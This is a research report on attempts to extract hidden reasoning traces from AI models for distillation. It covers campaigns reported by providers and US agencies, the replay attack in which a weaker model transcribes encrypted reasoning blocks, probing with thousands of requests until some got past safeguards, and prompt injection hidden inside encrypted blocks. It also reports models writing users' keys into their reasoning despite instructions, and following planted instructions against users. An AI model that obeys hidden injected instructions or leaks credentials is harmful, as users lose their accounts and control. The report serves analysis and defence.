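The reversal is probably because exact traces teach a student to reason at length, with false starts and checks, whereas summaries teach it to be brief. Longer reasoning helps only if the student has time to finish. This would fit the mathematics results, where students could write only 2,048 tokens and full traces had little or no advantage on hard problems after reinforcement learning.

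If so, exact traces have an advantage in the conditions that matter most for security, because someone using a copied model to break into a valuable system could let it work for a long time. OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking skills. The result at the largest budget supports this conclusion, but the results at smaller budgets are evidence against it, because a rival would do better at those budgets with the text OpenAI already provides.

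Both news reports give the direction of the results but not the size of the differences. The comparison, as they describe it, also omits a rival's best alternative, which is to train on traces that another model has reconstructed from the visible text. Visible text is often poor training material until it has been expanded this way, so the gap between exact traces and good reconstructions may be smaller than the one OpenAI measured.

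### Traces that are hard to read

The value of a trace also depends on the model that learns from it. Luo and colleagues tested whether one model could use reasoning obtained by redirection from another when it was included in the prompt. Reasoning from most source models lost little of its usefulness. The exception was GPT-6 Astra. Stronger models could use its reasoning almost perfectly, but weaker ones made less use of it and sometimes failed to give the right answer even when the text already contained it.

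Astra writes much less than the other models. To check that 420,261 divided by 101 is 4,161, Claude Opus 4.8 multiplies 101 by 4,000 and by 161, then adds the results. Astra writes the three numbers almost without punctuation, followed by "yes". In an algebra problem, Astra writes two equations and then a factored result, skipping the several lines Claude takes to reach it. A standard compression program also shrank Astra's text less than any other model's, which suggests that Astra's text contains little repetition.

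None of these models trained on the reasoning. A student trained on thousands of such texts might learn the shorthand, and a rival could first have a stronger model write out the missing steps, much as the small Llama model expanded summaries. Terse reasoning is probably a bigger obstacle for a small company with a weak student than for a laboratory whose model is close to Astra. Still, for some students, a longer reconstruction could be more useful training text than an exact copy.

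### The price of a trace

Cost hardly affects the choice between these methods. Zhang and colleagues calculated that collecting GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries for 10,000 questions cost $173.28, or less than two cents each. At $4.50 per million output tokens, that sum would buy at most about 3,850 output tokens per question, including the hidden reasoning. Transcribing 10,000 traces costs about $720, or roughly seven cents each. That is about four times as much, but the ratio is only a rough guide because prices depend on the model and the length of its traces.

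A rival would want far more than 10,000 examples. OpenThoughts3, a later version of the public collection, has 1.2 million. At the same rates, 1.2 million visible outputs would cost about $21,000, and the same number of transcribed traces about $86,000. Reconstruction also requires computing time on the rival's own machines, but the expansion step needs little compared with the reinforcement learning that would follow. Either sum is trivial for a company training a frontier model, so even a small advantage from exact traces would justify the extra money, provided the company could collect them without losing its accounts.

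The risk therefore depends on how much better the exact traces are than reconstructed ones. A rival who transcribes hidden traces gains the same advantage that the provider preserves by hiding them, and the better reconstruction works, the smaller that advantage is. So a provider can't cite effective reconstruction as proof that its hidden traces are in danger, and a critic who considers hiding pointless because reconstruction works so well can't also treat transcription as a major new threat to the provider's lead.

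How much a recovered trace adds may depend on the rival. A developer with a small model and ordinary mathematics problems can already get most of the benefit from free traces or expanded summaries. A well-funded laboratory that wants its model to work for hours on difficult programming or security tasks has fewer substitutes, and OpenAI's result at the largest budget suggests that exact traces may still help it after reinforcement learning. A provider that is far ahead of every open model and hides its traces, but publishes detailed summaries, may be giving away part of what it is trying to protect. When Zhang and colleagues' reconstructing model had only a weak open model to learn from, it needed R1's summaries to produce text that improved students on average.

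## Extraction campaigns reported by providers and governments

The training experiments show what a rival might gain from hidden reasoning traces, but not whether any rival is collecting them. Almost all the evidence on that comes from the US government and the companies whose models are the targets. Their accusations often combine three claims: that someone tried to extract a model's reasoning, that the attempt worked, and that the result improved a competing model. The evidence is good for the first claim, fair for the second and poor for the third.

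### Accusations from February to July 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used proxy services, which resell access and open new accounts when Anthropic bans the old ones.

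Most of this traffic had little to do with reasoning traces. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and targeted Claude's skill at programming and using tools. Moonshot mainly sought similar skills in its 3.4 million exchanges, but later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces. DeepSeek had just over 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total. In some of them, it asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, which is a form of reconstruction done by the teacher model itself.

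Anthropic gave fairly specific grounds for naming the companies. It used network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and that details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It didn't publish the underlying data, so outsiders can't check these claims.

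Google and OpenAI made their own complaints the same month. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*, one campaign sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests, and Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge. In a memo to the House committee on China, quoted in part by Just Security, OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect the outputs of US models for distillation and used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's access restrictions. The quoted passages concern outputs in general and don't mention hidden reasoning.

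In an April memo, the White House accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander" (PC Gamer). In June Anthropic accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of the largest known distillation attack on Claude. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) dates the alleged campaign from 22 April to 5 June.

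### Anthropic's report on seven companies

In September, Anthropic published a much fuller account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies and features reasoning traces far more prominently than the February report did. The table gives the periods for which Anthropic published counts, but the campaigns may have lasted longer.

| Company | Period counted (2026) | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it did |
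| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Made Claude reason in visible text |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Replayed encrypted reasoning blocks; passed customers' requests to Claude |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Replayed encrypted reasoning blocks; passed customers' requests to Claude |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Extracted traces, then had Claude clean them up |
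| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Ran its own customers' past sessions through Claude |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Bought other people's exchanges with Claude |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Resold access to Claude through a shell company, probably to collect exchanges |

These numbers count exchanges with Claude, not stolen traces. Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and Moonshot presented Claude's replies as coming from its own Kimi model. Some exchanges therefore served customers, whether or not the companies also kept them for training. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research and development. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in ten days that passed through a system for cleaning traces Zhipu had already captured. That count doesn't show how many traces there were.

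Alibaba's campaign was by far the largest, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Alibaba used redirection, so it turned newly written reasoning rather than hidden traces into training data. Better protection for encrypted blocks would therefore not have affected the campaign.

Moonshot and DeepSeek used transcription, replaying Claude's encrypted blocks in new sessions. Green had reported this weakness in May to Anthropic, which at the time saw no security implications in replay. Anthropic's count for Moonshot begins that month, but its report doesn't give the date of the first replay, so it is unclear whether Moonshot learned of the weakness from Green's blog post or found it independently. The February report shows that Moonshot was interested in Claude's traces before the post.

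A recovered trace may need work before it is useful. Zhipu, for example, rotated through 273 accounts to collect reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8, then sent the captured text back to Claude for cleaning. It may have wanted to remove copying errors or put everything in one format.

Anthropic also described how one unnamed company searched for an extraction method that worked. The company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Claude or its safeguards rejected the vast majority, but a few succeeded, and the company based a larger campaign on those techniques.

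### The US agencies' advisory

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. Anthropic's September report covers all of these except StepFun, and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime.

The agencies alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. According to MeriTalk, the targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists the models each company targeted and how that company disguised its requests. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies also thought the Chinese government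 was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker allegation than saying it directed or supported them.

The advisory covers more than hidden reasoning. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) mentions attempts to extract chains of thought, along with software that switched automatically to another access route when a provider blocked one. The companies also allegedly tested whether a provider had altered its model's behaviour to hinder them. If so, suspected distillers might notice if a provider quietly made its outputs worse for them.

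The advisory's figures are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. The counts in the September report add up to about 190 million exchanges with Claude alone in a few months of 2026, while the agencies describe "millions" of interactions with four companies' models over almost two years. The agencies may have used a narrower definition or older data, or worded the total loosely, so their figure is best read as a minimum.

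It is also unclear how much of the advisory is independent evidence. Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, and OpenAI had sent Congress its memo. The agencies' information about Gemini and Grok must have come from elsewhere, possibly from Google and xAI.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. It said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and distillation is a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet. The agencies had also described distillation as legitimate. They objected to the misuse of accounts, the proxies and the efforts to get around providers' controls. The ministry's general defence of distillation does not address these objections.

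### OpenAI's disclosure

On 30 September OpenAI described a campaign aimed specifically at hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July, and the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* gives a fuller chronology. Activity began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw more than 4,000 users send 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern. It then found related activity in a wider cluster of more than 15,000 users, and had shut down the whole cluster by 28 July.

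One method was to replay encrypted reasoning in another conversation and have a model transcribe it. OpenAI stressed that the operators had not broken its encryption or reached its stored conversations. It called the method novel (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). Using it at this scale may have been new, but Green had reported replay to OpenAI in May.

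OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but did not know whether all the operators belonged to one group. Johnson notes that the announcement contains no technical evidence for the attribution, and that OpenAI refused to provide more, citing security. The accusation is therefore vaguer than the one Anthropic made in February, when it described the kinds of evidence that led it to each company.

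OpenAI also cautioned that the requests on the two peak days were attempts and "not necessarily successful". According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the announcement omits the success rate, the names of the targeted models, and the number of users with links to Moonshot.

The known volume was small. On the two peak days, the average was about

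*16,000 / 4,000 = 4 requests per user*,

compared with more than 800 per account on the busiest day of Alibaba's campaign. Spreading requests this thinly would help an operator avoid notice. But even if each request had produced a complete trace, the total would have been 16,000, only slightly more than the 10,000 examples that Zhang and colleagues used to train small students, and about 1% of the size of the OpenThoughts3 collection. The real number was probably lower, because Panfilov and colleagues had to make repeated attempts to get traces out of GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI gave no total for the whole month, however, so the operators may have collected more on other days.

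Some of the earliest activity could also have been harmless. Panfilov and colleagues were testing the same weakness in early July, and other researchers may have been following up Green's post. Such research can't explain thousands of users in two days, but it does make it uncertain that a hostile campaign began on 1 July.

### How good the evidence is that extraction happened

The evidence of attempts to extract hidden reasoning traces is strong. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and three US agencies describe similar behaviour, and several companies appear in more than one account. The attempts also make commercial sense, since a trace costs cents and a well-funded rival might learn something from it that visible answers don't contain.

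It is less certain who was behind each attempt. Chinese companies share proxy services, and Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through accounts in one of the networks that Alibaba used. An investigator could easily attribute traffic in such a network to the wrong company. Anthropic expresses high confidence in its attributions, but nobody outside the company has tested them. It does know details such as how DeepSeek selected customers' requests for forwarding, which suggests that it had evidence beyond network addresses.

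All the accusers have something to gain. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also favours restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and argued in its February report that distillation strengthens the case for doing so. The US government is competing with China over technology. These interests are more a reason to be wary of totals that mix distillation with ordinary use, and of phrases like "largest attack", than to think the companies invented the campaigns.

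There is fairly good evidence that some extraction from Claude succeeded. Anthropic's admission that some attempts got through its defences is more credible than most of its claims, because it makes its own product look worse. Independent experiments also show that the methods worked on similar models around the time of the reported campaigns. Panfilov and colleagues transcribed traces from Opus 4.8 in early July, during the period covered by Anthropic's count for Moonshot. Luo and colleagues' redirection method also worked well on Opus 4.8 for programming problems, so Alibaba's approach could well have produced useful material from the slightly older Opus models it targeted.

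There is good evidence that hidden reasoning could be extracted from OpenAI's models. OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses that researchers had reported to it, and it closed a route by which someone holding another user's encrypted reasoning could recover the contents. There is little evidence that the reported July campaign achieved much, and it is unknown whether its operators recovered many traces.

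Providers could disclose much more than they have about how successful extraction attempts were. When an attacker gets Claude to transcribe a block of hidden reasoning, Anthropic's servers handle both the original and the visible copy. If the company kept both, it could calculate how many attempts produced a copy and how accurate the copies were. Its report includes no such figures. Publishing a success rate might help attackers a little, but publishing a range for July after the attack had stopped working probably would not.

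### Whether extraction improved a rival's model

Anthropic goes further and links the stolen text to particular models. It says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and Moonshot extracted traces to train its own models. It is more careful about Zhipu, saying only that the company probably used text cleaned and graded by Claude at every stage of its training process.

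Providers don't normally see a rival's training runs, but Anthropic may have had a partial view of these. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training, and Alibaba used Claude to help build its systems for developing models. Claude's logs could therefore contain evidence of where the data went, though Anthropic doesn't say whether this is how it knows.

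Even proof that a company trained on stolen reasoning traces would not show that the traces improved its model. Only that company could test this, by training the same model without them. Anthropic says its internal research found large gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no numbers and doesn't separate the effect of hidden reasoning from that of visible answers. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

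The most specific public accusation concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model released on 16 July. Six days later, Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Moonshot denied that K3 was the product of distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

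Anthropic's September report only partly supports Kratsios. The customer requests that Moonshot forwarded to Claude in one ten-day period went overwhelmingly to Opus models. The report describes only one attempt on Fable in detail, by Zhipu, which gave up because of Fable's safeguards. In tests by Panfilov and colleagues, Fable 5 was the only Claude model whose encrypted blocks no other model could read. The government may have information that Anthropic left out, but it has not published any.

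The activity that OpenAI reported probably came too late to contribute much to Moonshot's K3, although Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that Moonshot used OpenAI's models to develop it. The spike in activity came more than a week after K3's release, so K3 as released can't have been trained on those traces. Only the low-volume activity from 1 July came before the release, and K3 would have been nearly finished by then because it was due out in two weeks. Traces from late July could at most have helped a later version.

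The dates of the campaigns against Claude fit much better. Moonshot's first reported campaign had ended, or at least become public, by February, and part of the second came before K3's release. But Anthropic doesn't break down its May-to-July figure by month or say which Kimi models used the traces.

### The test on Kimi K3

Panfilov and colleagues looked for signs of distillation in K3 itself. They had decoded traces of Claude Opus 4.8's hidden reasoning, so they could check whether K3 responded to them unusually. If K3 had trained on many such traces followed by Claude's answers, the first few words of a trace might be enough to make it write like Claude.

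The researchers used 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, half of them in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). For each question, they put the first 1% of Opus's decoded trace at the start of K3's reasoning, then let K3 write the rest of its reasoning and its entire answer. They compared these answers with those K3 wrote without any of Opus's trace. As a control, they did the same with another model, Inkling.

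The researchers scored each model's answer by its overlap in single words, word pairs and word triples with the first 100 tokens of Opus's answer. They sampled the model many times, took the best match from batches of 1, 10, 50 and 100 answers, and averaged the results. They also swapped the two models' own traces to see whether any opening from another model would have the same effect, this time measuring overlap with the answer of whichever model had supplied the opening.

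| Model tested | Source of the opening | Questions | Overlap without opening | Overlap with opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | STEM | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | Other | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | STEM | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | Other | 0.239 | 0.241 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | STEM | 0.337 | 0.359 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | Other | 0.263 | 0.272 |
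| Inkling | Kimi K3 | STEM | 0.411 | 0.414 |
| Inkling | Kimi K3 | Other | 0.306 | 0.320 |

The opening from Opus nearly doubled K3's overlap with Opus on STEM questions and raised it on 29 of the 30 questions overall. The other tests showed no similar effect. After a Bonferroni correction for the eight comparisons, which multiplies each *p*-value by eight, the values for K3 with Opus's openings are about 0.00014 and 0.00005. The smallest of the other corrected values is 0.26 (0.033 before correction). The effect on K3 is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

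The cause is much less clear. In one printed example, the opening is "This is a known". Given those four words, K3 continues in ordinary sentences, as Opus did. Without them, it writes clipped notes such as "We need derive coordinates." K3 seems able to reason in more than one style, and a few words of normal English may be enough to make it switch. Without any opening, K3's answers were also less similar to Opus's than Inkling's were, so K3 had more room to become similar.

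The swapped openings are some evidence against this explanation, since Inkling's reasoning did not make K3 significantly more like Inkling. But on STEM questions, K3's answers already overlapped far more with Inkling's than with Opus's, so the opening may have had less room to change them. A better control would be an opening that a person wrote in Claude's style, or one from a model that Moonshot could not have copied.

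The researchers also measured perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens *x₁, …, xₙ*, it is

*perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )*.

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a 100% probability, and a perplexity of 10 is equivalent to giving each token a 10% probability. K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 predicted passages of decoded reasoning and answers from Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol much better than Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. The gap could partly reflect K3's size, because large models generally predict text better than small ones and news reports described K3 at its release as the largest open-weight model in the world.

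In another test, the researchers looked at the style of the reasoning. A short opening from Opus moved both K3 and GLM-5.2 towards Opus's style, and one from Sol moved K3 towards Sol's. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Inkling showed no comparable change. This pattern partly matches Anthropic's accusations, which include Moonshot and Zhipu. The negative result doesn't rule out extraction by DeepSeek. Anthropic's count for the company covers only exchanges in July, and the paper is dated 10 August, so the DeepSeek models tested were probably finished before those exchanges took place.

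Panfilov and colleagues state that their analysis cannot establish distillation. They had few questions, mostly from standard tests, and the decoded traces may contain errors. They couldn't collect more data because the providers had already closed the weakness. They also couldn't control how the hosting companies ran K3 and the other models.

Even if K3 learned from Claude, the test can't show how Moonshot got the text. Moonshot could have trained K3 on Claude's visible answers, on reasoning that Claude wrote in visible text, or on the thinking that Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed to customers in 2025. Each might teach a model to connect Claude's way of reasoning with its way of answering, without anyone decoding a hidden trace. Repeating the test on Kimi models from before and after each reported campaign would help narrow down the source.

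## Leaked secrets and other harms to users

The replay method that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly used on Claude to get training data could also uncover other people's passwords. Developers often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents, for example so that others can reproduce an experiment. A log may include encrypted reasoning blocks, which the developer can delete but can't read or edit. A developer who removes every secret from the visible text may still publish a copy inside a block. Before the providers' fixes, anyone who downloaded the log could have had a weak model transcribe that copy.

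### Secrets in public logs

Panfilov and colleagues looked for such secrets in 6,708 sessions that people had posted on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code, models and data. They transcribed 315,320 blocks, all from OpenAI and Anthropic models, and used language models to search the transcripts. They found at least one sensitive item in 1,028 blocks (0.3%) and 328 sessions (4.9%).

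The rate per session is higher because a session had 47 blocks on average. If leaks were scattered at random among the blocks, though, even more sessions would have had one, up to about

*1 − (1 − 0.0033)⁴⁷ ≈ 14%*.

Instead, the affected sessions had about three leaking blocks each. A model that is working with a password probably mentions it more than once.

Both percentages include sessions from benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. One benchmark, ClawBench, has agents do everyday online tasks for an invented person called Alex Green, whose details include a passport and a payment card. Leaking those details harms nobody, so the table gives separate figures for genuine sessions, those not from a benchmark. The table counts each distinct value once.

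| Information found | All sessions | Genuine sessions | Genuine sessions, only in the reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| API keys | 69 | 62 | 11 |
| Passwords | 72 | 33 | 2 |
| Access tokens | 30 | 24 | 3 |
| Private keys | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Names, addresses and other personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| File paths and other technical details | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

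Benchmark sessions account for 44% of the personal information and 31% of the credentials (the first four rows). The 126 credentials from genuine sessions are the most serious finding, because a stranger can use a working key or password to get into an account immediately. Some of the personal information may belong to people who have never used an AI model. In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks the commission on a list of hair appointments that appears to include the customers' names.

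However, extraction did little extra damage to the people who had posted the secrets in this sample, because 640 of the 704 items (91%) also appeared in the visible log, where anyone could read them. Extraction exposed only the other 64, of which 16 were credentials. Panfilov and colleagues argue that this small share is not the main concern, because the blocks would still have contained all 62 API keys if every developer had cleaned the visible text. That is a good reason not to rely on cleaning the text.

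### How secrets get into the reasoning

Cleaning up a session can itself cause a leak. When a developer asks an agent to anonymise a session, the model goes back through the history and, in its hidden reasoning, writes down the values it needs to remove. The visible log may end up clean while the newest reasoning block lists everything sensitive. Panfilov and colleagues describe this as a recurring trigger for leaks but don't say how many it caused. In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 Codex writes out the API keys it has to remove before a project goes on GitHub. In another, a user has pasted a key into the chat, and Claude Haiku 4.5 copies the whole key into its reasoning and then adds, "I should NOT repeat the key in my response."

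Secrets can also come from outside the conversation if the agent has a memory of earlier work. The scan can't distinguish these secrets from ones a developer deleted from the visible text before posting the log.

Earlier research on open models helps explain why instructions don't prevent these leaks. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Tommaso Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models an invented user's profile and asked whether to share a detail, such as the user's age, in a given situation, such as booking a restaurant. They told the models to replace private details with placeholders while reasoning. Seven of the eight reasoning models used placeholders in about 1% of their traces or fewer, and the eighth in 5%. Real private details appeared in 19% to 78% of traces, depending on the model. In a sample the researchers classified by hand, about three-quarters of the leaks were simple recollection.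 A model deciding whether to share the user's age, for example, began by writing it down.

These rates are far above the 0.3% in the scan because every prompt contained a full profile and asked about one item in it. They are weak evidence of how often ordinary sessions leak. But the mechanism probably applies to closed models, since they also have to identify a password before they can remove it.

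Green and colleagues also found that increasing the reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens raised the privacy score for answers by about 10 percentage points, but also raised the share of traces containing private details by about 12 points. A user who saw only the answers would think that privacy had improved. Replacing the private details in a trace before the model answered improved the privacy of answers by 3 points on average but made the models 8 points worse at sharing details when they should.

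*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) extends this work to confidential records about other people. In four families of open-weight models, 3% to 49% of complete replies exposed protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. The models also sometimes translated German, French or Italian records into English as they reasoned, so a search for the original wording could miss the leak.

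### How reliable the counts are

Panfilov and colleagues labelled the transcripts in two rounds. In the first, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 27,165 blocks, many of which contained only placeholders or the names of settings. The second round was stricter but covered only 6,950 of the flagged blocks, and 15% of those contained real leaks. At the same rate, all the flagged blocks together would include about 4,000 real leaks, or 1.3% of all the blocks in the scan. This estimate is too high if the researchers picked the most suspicious blocks for the second round, but the published rate of 0.3% could easily be too low.

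Some of the 704 items were probably harmless. In the second round, the labelling model classified credentials by their form. Its instructions were to ignore any statement that a key had expired or was only for testing, and to count doubtful cases as real, so some of the 62 API keys may have been useless to a thief. The instructions also said not to count file paths, yet 279 of the 704 items are paths, possibly because the model sometimes classified several values together and had to accept the whole group if one of them was real.

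Copying errors could inflate the number of secrets found only in the reasoning. If the transcribing model gets one character of a long key wrong, the miscopied key would count as a new secret because it appears nowhere in the visible log. But 51 of the 62 API keys appeared elsewhere in their logs, which suggests that the transcripts usually reproduced keys correctly. The ClawBench sessions provide another check, because Alex Green's details are public. His name and email address appear in the transcribed reasoning of both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

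The sample is also unusual. People who publish their sessions may be more careful than other users, or may choose sessions that contain few secrets. Panfilov and colleagues did not search every public log, and they expect private logs to contain more secrets. That seems likely for a company whose agents work on live systems. But an attacker would first have to obtain those logs, and would then have the visible text too.

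Plain-text leaks are a much larger problem so far. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* (2026) reports that GitGuardian, a security company, found 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* offers a closer comparison. It reports that the security company Apiiro searched 104,185 public settings files in which Claude Code stores commands a user has approved, and found 2,539 secrets, or 2.4 per hundred files. The reasoning blocks yielded 1.9 genuine credentials per hundred sessions, so a session log may contain about as many secrets as one of these files. A thief would still have little reason to start with encrypted blocks when so many secrets are available in plain text.

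### Dangerous details and hidden instructions

Panfilov and colleagues also demonstrated two harms that don't involve leaked secrets. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a harmless answer, but its transcribed reasoning contained details that could help someone cause harm. Providers train models to keep such details out of their answers, but not necessarily out of their reasoning. Extraction could therefore give a malicious user information missing from the answer, which they could use to harm people with no connection to the provider.

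One example can't show how often this happens, whether the hidden details are more useful than what a web search would find, or whether a model would reason as freely about a much more dangerous subject.

The other demonstration was a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. Here the instructions were inside an encrypted block. If a user resumes a shared session that contains such a block, the model treats it as its own earlier reasoning and may act on it. A careful user or a monitoring program can sometimes find an ordinary injected instruction in the readable text, but an instruction inside an encrypted block doesn't appear there. Panfilov and colleagues got a model to follow planted instructions against the user's interests in two tests, one with OpenAI's models and one with Anthropic's. In the Anthropic test, the model kept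 following the instructions as it worked through a long research session.

A rough formula for the practical risk is

*expected harm = opportunities × P(attempt) × P(success) × damage*.

The two tests show that *P(success)* was above zero under conditions the researchers chose, but they don't provide a success rate. The number of opportunities is also unknown, because the attack requires a victim to resume a session from someone untrustworthy. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that people might do this to avoid repeating an expensive research run, but they have no figures on how common it is. A proof of concept like this gives a provider good reason to fix the weakness, but little basis for estimating how many users were in danger.

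The public-log scan is stronger evidence because it found actual opportunities for theft in logs that real developers had posted, though it found no thefts. However, if the exchanges with Claude that SenseTime allegedly bought contained encrypted blocks, those blocks could have exposed the original users to SenseTime.

### Logs that are already public

The attack no longer works, but the old blocks are still in any log that its owner has not removed or cleaned. Because those blocks are not tied to an account or conversation, Panfilov and colleagues think the only complete remedy is for providers to retire the old encryption keys and reject every block made with them. This would also stop customers from continuing old sessions with the model's earlier reasoning. If a provider keeps the keys to avoid this, someone may find a new way to read the old blocks. Retiring the keys would not protect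 secrets that someone has already transcribed.

For new logs, Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to remove all reasoning blocks before publication if the agent had access to anything private. Other people can then read the session but can't resume it with its original reasoning. Developers still have to clean the visible text, where most of the secrets in the scan appeared.

Panfilov and colleagues say that developers who have already published logs should treat any sensitive information in the reasoning as breached. *AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ 過去にログを公開した開発者は要注意* (Raymond, 2026) recommends checking old logs for keys and passwords and changing them where necessary. Since developers can't read the reasoning blocks, the safest course is to change every credential the agent could have seen.

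Deleting the log is not enough, because GitHub projects normally keep their earlier versions. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent recovered a key that the next commit had deleted. It also describes a real attack that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, where an agent found a secret on GitHub and began taking data with it five minutes after starting its search. That secret was in plain text, but a thief who had already transcribed a key from an encrypted block could use it just as quickly.

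## Fixes by providers and how well they have held

In August 2026 the replay attack that Panfilov and colleagues had reported stopped working on OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models. The same month, the security company Xint found another way to read the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. Providers have since added more defences, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures that suggest large improvements.

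### What each defence stops and costs

The table lists the main defences that providers use or could use. None of them stops a rival from reconstructing reasoning from visible answers.

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep traces on the provider's servers | Moving blocks between accounts, conversations or models | Getting the original model to repeat its trace | Unavailable to customers who forbid storage |
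| Bind blocks to a customer and conversation | Replay, including of other people's blocks | Attacks within the original conversation | Developers can't freely edit a conversation |
| Bar other models from reading a block | Transcription by a weaker model | Transcription by the original model | Customers lose the reasoning when they switch models |
| Train the model to refuse | Many direct and disguised requests | New wordings | Some refusals of innocent questions |
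| Scan requests and outputs | Recognisable attempts and leaks | Paraphrased or disguised copies | Computing time, delays and false alarms |
| Withhold token counts | Checking a copy's length | The copying itself | Customers can't check their bills |
| Delete traces after each turn | Transcription from old conversations | Extraction during the turn | Slightly worse work on long tasks |
| Close accounts | Large campaigns from linked accounts | Small or well-disguised campaigns | Lost revenue and mistaken bans |

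Binding is probably the defence that developers notice most. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), if any earlier part of a conversation with GPT-6.2 changes, OpenAI's server discards all the reasoning that came after that part. But developers often have innocent reasons to make such changes. Suppose an agent has taken 40 steps, and its developer shortens a long search result from step 10 to save money. The model loses its reasoning from the last 30 steps and has to work things out again, which takes longer, costs more and may give a worse answer. OpenAI therefore advises developers to only add to the end of a conversation.

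Anthropic has introduced similar limits in stages. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created since 31 August can't change certain earlier parts of a conversation, according to the French technology site KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Existing customers therefore don't have to rewrite their software, but older accounts are presumably now more valuable to distillers. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning trace. Both companies also stop older, less protected models from reading their newer models' reasoning.

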